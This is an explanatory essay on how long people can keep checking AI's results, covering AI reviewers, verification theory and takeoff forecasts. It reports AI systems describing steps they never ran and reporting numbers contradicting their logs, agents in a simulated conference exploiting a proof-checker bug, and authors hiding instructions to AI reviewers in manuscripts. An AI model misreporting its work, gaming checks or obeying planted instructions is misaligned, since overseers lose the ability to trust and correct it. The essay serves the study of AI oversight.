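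Better instructions or training might fix some of the models' odder mistakes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

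The models' scores ranged from about 41% to 60%, and only Fable 5 did better than chance, by a narrow margin. With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. A larger test would help. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine learning proposals with reviewers' scores for soundness, enough to narrow the range for guessing to about 47–53%.

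*TasteVal* and *TASTE* test different skills, which may be why their results seem to conflict. In *TasteVal*, where Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts, the models saw the results of each experiment before choosing the next. In *TASTE*, they had to predict whether other people would like an idea that nobody had tried. A model or a person could be good at the first task and bad at the second.

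In another recent test, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open scientific problems, according to Inc. Russia. GPT-6 Astra reviewed each of the 135 resulting papers four times and failed 114 of them for violations of scientific integrity. Most often, the systems had described steps they never carried out, and some had reported numbers that contradicted their own logs. A person can confirm such a contradiction in minutes by comparing the paper with the log, but on scientific quality, human scientists agreed with GPT-6 Astra only about two-thirds of the time. GPT-6 Astra also cleared 11 of its own papers, compared with six for the next best system. It may have committed the fewest violations, but it would be safer to have a different model check this.

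An AI reviewer can also look more reliable when tested on a fixed set of papers than it will be in use, as Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of AI in scientific publishing. Authors can revise a draft in response to the AI's criticisms and run it through again until the score goes up, without improving the evidence. Some have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts.

### Does every checker need another checker?

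If people need a second AI to check the first, they may need a third to check the second, and so on. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) turns this worry into a mathematical argument in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. The argument starts from Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, under which no program can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, such as never producing an unsafe output. Gumbau Mezquita argues that any AI able to audit a fully general AI would have to be fully general too, so the theorem also applies to the auditor, and adding more auditors never leads to an unconditional guarantee.

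Rice's theorem rules out a checking method that works for every program, but it doesn't rule out checking a particular result. One multiplication was enough to check the factors of RSA-260, without any guarantee about the method or the person behind them. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that one fixed system could in principle be verified at one moment, though the computation could be impossibly long.

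A checker doesn't have to be as capable as the system that produced the result. The small kernel of the Lean proof assistant can't find interesting proofs, but it could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis written in Lean. People can inspect a checker this simple themselves, so they don't need another system to check it.

The argument is stronger for work without an exact test. If an AI judge approves a research plan, a person needs some reason to trust the judge. One way to test the judge is to plant 100 known faults in plans and count how many it finds. If it finds 80, its true detection rate for faults of that kind is probably between about 72% and 88%. This test doesn't require a second AI, but people have to be able to recognise the faults they plant, and those may be easier to find than the ones an AI makes on its own.

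The measurement also applies only to the version of the judge that was tested. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no program can decide, for every self-modifying system, whether a property that holds now will still hold after the next change. In practice, people would have to repeat the test after every update, and a new version of the AI author may make kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to plant in the test.

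## How long people could go on checking the results

People already leave much of AI's output unchecked, and the unchecked share will grow as AI produces more, even if AI never reasons better than a human expert. Given enough time, people could still check any particular result they cared about, until AI began to use ideas they couldn't follow. Some forecasters expect AI to make the best human AI researchers redundant in 2027 and to reason better than human experts soon afterwards. Others expect full automation to take until about 2040.

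### Three ways to lose the ability to check

AI could produce too many results for the available reviewers, a single result too large for anyone to read, or a result built on ideas that people can't understand. Speed, memory and copies are enough to cause the first two problems, but the third requires an AI that reasons better than people.

Suppose a company's reviewers can check ten times as much as its AI now produces, and the output grows by a factor of g every year. The number of years until the output exceeds their review capacity is:

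t = ln 10 / ln g

If output grows tenfold a year, as fast as the cautious estimate for effective computing power, the reviewers have one year. Doubling their number would gain them less than four months (ln 2 / ln 10 ≈ 0.3 years). Output will probably grow more slowly than computing power, but hiring can only delay the problem. The reviewers could still choose what to check. For example, a hospital could check the program that calculates drug doses and leave the canteen's menu planner unchecked.

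Choosing which results to check doesn't help if the one that matters is too large to check. Just reading the Riemann proof would take more than half a working life, though a proof checker removes that limit for mathematics. A plan for a national electricity grid could be just as long, and no program can confirm that the plan is good.

An idea is beyond human understanding only if a capable person couldn't learn it with any amount of time and help. A mathematician in 1600 couldn't have followed a page of calculus but could have learned to, so calculus was only unfamiliar. Nobody can give an example of an idea that is beyond people, because anyone who understood it well enough to explain it would show that people can learn it. But a dog can't learn long division however it is taught, and it's very unlikely that human minds are the first without such a limit.

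More reviewers, better tools or slower AI can all help when there are too many results to check or they are too large, but not when a result depends on an idea that nobody can learn. How long people could go on checking therefore depends largely on how soon AI reasons better than they do.

### The case for a short regime

An AI that matches the best AI researchers can work on its own successor. If it speeds up the search for better reasoning, the period when people can still check AI results could end quickly.

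How quickly AI outgrows people's ability to check its results depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. Suppose AI's abilities double in a year. If each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, ten doublings take about four and a half years. If every doubling takes a year, they take ten years, and if each takes 25% longer than the last, they take 33. Nobody has measured this change in doubling time well, and small differences in it determine whether the period when people can still check the results is short or lasts a generation.

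*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known account of a short regime. For the forecast behind it, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, assumed that the first milestone would arrive in March 2027 and estimated when the others would follow:

| Milestone | Ability | Median date | 80% range | Speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
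| Superhuman coder | does the best coder's job, faster and in many copies | March 2027 (assumed) | – | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | does the best AI researcher's job, faster and in many copies | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | is vastly better at AI research than the best person | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 | 250 times |
| Artificial superintelligence | is much better than the best person at every cognitive task | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 | 2,000 times |

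A company with superhuman coders could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers. Each would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that coding as a whole would become about 100 times as fast, but software progress only five times as fast, because experiments still take time and people still have to decide which ones to run.

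The superhuman AI researcher is close to a superhuman general AI limited to one field, since it matches the best human in skill and its other advantages are speed and numbers. In the forecast, an AI vastly better at research than any person follows only about four months later. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that people working without AI would need 19 years to make the same progress. To do it in four months, AI would have to work 57 times as fast on average, which is plausible only if the speed-up rises from 25 times towards 250 times during those months.

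The forecast also allows for a long regime. The 19-year figure is the middle of a range from 2.3 to 380 years, and the 80% range for superintelligence extends past 2100. Kokotajlo and Lifland later added that they had relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

They have since revised their dates in both directions. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model that put fully automated coding three to five years later than before. Lifland's own median for it was mid-2032, and he gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year and a 60% chance within three. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. They later raised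 this to about 75%.

After that, the forecast dates moved closer again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than expected. Their August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, brought the dates slightly closer. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Eleven months earlier, Lifland had expected automated coding, an easier milestone, in 2032. The November update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually everything would exist before 2028.

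METR's report on Anthropic was the main reason for the November change. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Even under the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of that speed-up had been less than 4%. One way to get 1.7 is to attribute 80% of a doubling in pace to AI, since 2<sup>0.8</sup> ≈ 1.7. But METR's full range for the overall acceleration was 1.3 to 3 times, for which the same calculation gives 1.2 to 2.4. A speed-up of 1.2 would have been much less surprising, so the forecast depends heavily on the estimate of overall acceleration, which outsiders can't check.

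It doesn't depend on AI research speeding up further, though. One of the group's simpler methods extends the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line and projects a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Another extrapolates from staff reports of their own productivity and projects one by mid-2028.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reached a similar view by looking at mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel calls the second stage superintelligence, and earlier in the year would have put it at least the better part of a decade away. By the definitions used here, it would be closer to the beginning of the intermediate regime, because the best experts might still be able to follow every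 step taken by an AI that is only as good as they are.

Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI already excels at. Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without doing either. Mathematicians want new concepts for their own sake, but an AI company mainly wants to know whether a change to its training recipe produces a better model, and it can find out by trying the change. Patel cites the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier from ideas that were already known.

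If Patel is right, AI needs persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields more than it needs better reasoning. Speed, memory and copies supply much of both. An AI no cleverer than its makers could then find the improvements needed to build a cleverer one. AI already seems to be taking over more of this work. By Anthropic's count, which Patel cites, Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

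Some experts see a substantial chance of an even faster outcome. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the debate method for checking AI, gives a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

### The case for a long regime

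#### New concepts

Today's models learned most of their concepts from people. Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind argues that this creates an abstraction barrier, meaning that a model can recombine concepts people have already put into words but can't discover fundamentally new ones by computation alone. On this view, discovering new concepts requires something that experiences the physical world and turns it into symbols, and until that happens AI is superhuman only in speed and memory. Genewein and colleagues, who include Lerchner, list the barrier among the possible obstacles to superintelligence.

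Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier with a thought experiment. Suppose a company trained a modern model on the usual amount of text, but the text contained only the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without concepts such as universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

The thought experiment probably shows less than it seems to. A brilliant scholar who had read the same books and never left the library wouldn't have found general relativity either. Physicists needed more than two centuries of work with telescopes, magnets and clocks, as well as new ideas. A fair test would let the AI order experiments. If it then succeeded, it would have lacked only data before, which a company can supply by connecting a model to a laboratory. Lerchner's claim that the discoverer must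 have experiences goes much further, and many philosophers and AI researchers would dispute it.

Even a milder version of the barrier would slow AI down. An AI could propose a thousand new physical laws in an afternoon, but somebody would have to test them. Genewein and colleagues think that if the barrier proves critical, it could limit the growth of intelligence to the pace of experimental science. That pace can be very slow. Copernicus proposed in 1543 that the Earth orbits the Sun, but astronomers didn't measure the resulting shift in a star's apparent position until 1838.

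The barrier would make checking easier in one respect, because if an AI can only recombine human concepts, an expert can in principle learn every concept in its work. But the barrier limits only a single instance. Genewein and colleagues think a large enough group of instances might still be a superintelligence, and it could certainly produce more work than people could read.

#### Measuring progress

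AI companies also need to check a model's work to improve the model. Training rewards a model for good results, so somebody or something has to recognise a good result. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and think self-improvement might stall or go wrong without a solution. Once a model surpasses human level, people can no longer compare its answer with a better human one.

In an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues, a group of agents took part in a simulated mathematics conference and tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the others. A company that trained its next model on those results would have taught it to cheat.

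If nobody can reliably measure good judgement in open-ended work, people will struggle to check that work, but AI companies will also struggle to train models that do it better than people. Progress would continue where a program can score the results. This somewhat weakens Patel's comparison with mathematics, because a company can easily test whether a new recipe makes a model better at programming, but not whether it makes the model better at choosing which problems to work on.

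In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects on society more than its capabilities do. For example, a hospital may take years to decide who is responsible for an AI's diagnosis, even if the AI is ready today. That delay would give people time to develop ways of checking AI in hospitals, but it wouldn't slow down an AI company that uses its own models.

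#### Running out of easy improvements

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that AI can keep improving itself for long without more chips and data. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion Patel hosted with Erdil and Kokotajlo, Erdil describes the scenario he doubts as a loop in which AIs use a fixed pool of computing power more and more efficiently and make perhaps ten years of progress in six months. He sees a 10–20% chance of this happening in the next three years, while Kokotajlo sees a chance of more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

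The two agree that even the lower figure justifies preparing. They disagree mainly about how much to trust a feedback loop that nobody has yet seen run by itself. The history of research gives some support to Erdil, because fields tend to get harder as they mature. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that sustaining Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s.

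An 18-fold increase in the number of AI researchers is not much. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many instances after about 15 months at the same cost. But the instances would also need computing power for their experiments. If each needs as much as a human researcher does, making the models cheaper to run would not provide enough for 18 times as many researchers.

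Steve Newman considered the same question in *Intermediate Superintelligence*, written when GPT-4 was current, and expected a messy period of years, if not decades. Newman suspected that extra intelligence might bring smaller and smaller gains on complex, open-ended problems. Much of the essay's evidence is out of date, since it describes AI as unable to handle any sizeable piece of software. The basic point could still be right, but AI progress has not yet slowed where Newman thought it might.

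In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel agrees with sceptics that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. Patel therefore considers it naive to look at GPT-6 and conclude that it can do all office work. They disagree about whether AI research needs those abilities. If it doesn't, AI could automate the research first and acquire the abilities as a result.

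### Whether a patient expert can understand anything correct

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can in principle understand anything that any mind can, because they are limited only in speed and memory, and machines can supply more of both. If he is right, an AI with a correct result can always explain it to a patient enough expert, and people will never lose the ability to check results just because the ideas are too hard to understand.

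A patient expert can follow every step of a formal proof, because each step applies a simple rule, but even the shortest proof may be too long to read. Suppose that every provable statement of n symbols had a proof of at most 2<sup>n</sup> symbols. A program could then determine whether any statement was provable by trying every text up to that length. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine provability for all statements. The same reasoning works for any other limit that a program can calculate, so some short statements have only enormously long proofs.

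Those statements may not interest anyone, and mathematicians have often found short explanations where they expected long ones. Still, an AI's result can be correct even if it has no explanation short enough for a person to follow in a lifetime.

Outside mathematics, a correct judgement may have no explanation in the usual sense. For example, an AI might predict which bridges will need repairs from 5,000 weak signs, such as slight changes in vibration. An engineer would learn very little from a list of all the signs and their weights. But the engineer could check the predictions by inspecting some of the bridges, without understanding how the AI made them.

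Deutsch's argument has a bigger gap when applied to checking, because it starts with a correct result and a reviewer doesn't know in advance whether the result is correct. An AI that can explain a true claim to a patient expert may also be able to make a false one sound convincing. The expert has to tell the two apart, and patience may not be enough for that, as the example of the flawed bridge design in 1,000 plausible steps shows.

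### The slow chief executive

Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who wrote *Keep the Future Human*, compares people in charge of advanced AI to a chief executive who is far slower than the company. The executive could fully understand every decision and still be unable to direct the business, because it would have moved on before they decided.

Aguirre's chapter *What are AGI and superintelligence?* describes superintelligence as at least many highly capable AIs running at 100 times human speed. A company running at that speed would do 100 hours of work, or two and a half working weeks, during a one-hour meeting with its chief executive. If it needed one decision from the executive for every eight hours of work, a request would arrive every 4.8 minutes. If each request took half an hour to understand, the executive could deal with fewer than one in six. If the executive took a day to notice a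 mistake, the company would already have spent 100 days building on it.

The comparison doesn't require the AI to reason better than the executive, so it also applies to the intermediate regime. It is also compatible with Deutsch's argument, because a patient expert might understand any one result given enough time and still be unable to keep up with a stream of them.

But people can pause an AI, unlike a real company. If the AI stops after every important decision and waits for approval, the executive keeps control, but the company loses most of its speed because, by Amdahl's law, the project can go no faster than the decisions. So the analogy shows that keeping control is possible but slow. The delay may be too long for a business whose competitors don't pause, which is one reason Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement.

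Executives in real companies also set goals and budgets without approving every decision. Boards meet a few times a year and direct companies that produce more paperwork than their members could ever read. Jarred Sumner managed the Bun port in a similar way. He could do this because Bun's tests could check the code as fast as the AI wrote it.

A board relies on accountants, lawyers and managers to check a company. They work at the same speed as the company and can lose their careers if they lie. If an AI company ran at 100 times human speed, only programs and other AIs would be fast enough to check it. Where good tests exist, an executive working at human speed might still do quite well. Where they don't, the executive would depend on AI checkers, which are still poor at judging open-ended work and may miss the same errors as the AIs they check.

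### What would show which case is right

The November forecast from Lifland and colleagues is specific enough to be proved wrong soon. They place the superhuman AI researcher at roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In OpenAI's survey, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team to keep their best coding agents. If that share is still around half at the end of 2027, the case for short timelines will have lost much of its support. Erdil expects that by then AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, which would be impressive but far short of automating all research.

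The companies' overall pace is a better sign than the amount of code they write. A short regime requires that pace to keep rising, well beyond the doubling METR estimates at Anthropic. If the companies report a steady pace for another two years while AI does a growing share of the research, something other than research labour must be holding them back. Outsiders could judge this only if the companies published more of the evidence.

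Researchers could test the abstraction barrier by following what happens to AI's ideas after publication. Dana Moshkovitz described the Unique Games proof as a completely new construction, which counts somewhat against the barrier, although a mathematical construction is not a concept drawn from the physical world. The barrier would look much weaker if scientists began to use AI-invented concepts in problems unrelated to the ones they came from, as they do with energy and entropy. If AI solved problems for years without producing such a concept, that would support Lerchner.

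The gap between checkable and open-ended work is easier to track. If models matched people on larger versions of *TASTE*, the test of judging research proposals, companies would have a better way to train good judgement into models, and people would have better AI tools for checking results. These two changes could come within months of each other, so the models that help people check AI's work might also shorten the time they can keep checking it.

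Researchers could test whether an AI's ideas are becoming too difficult for people by asking experts to judge single steps from its work, half of them with a planted flaw. The experts would have unlimited time and an AI tutor that doesn't know which steps are flawed. As long as they can tell the sound steps from the flawed ones, the remaining problems are the volume and size of the work. If they did no better than chance on steps that another test had confirmed, more time and more reviewers would not help.
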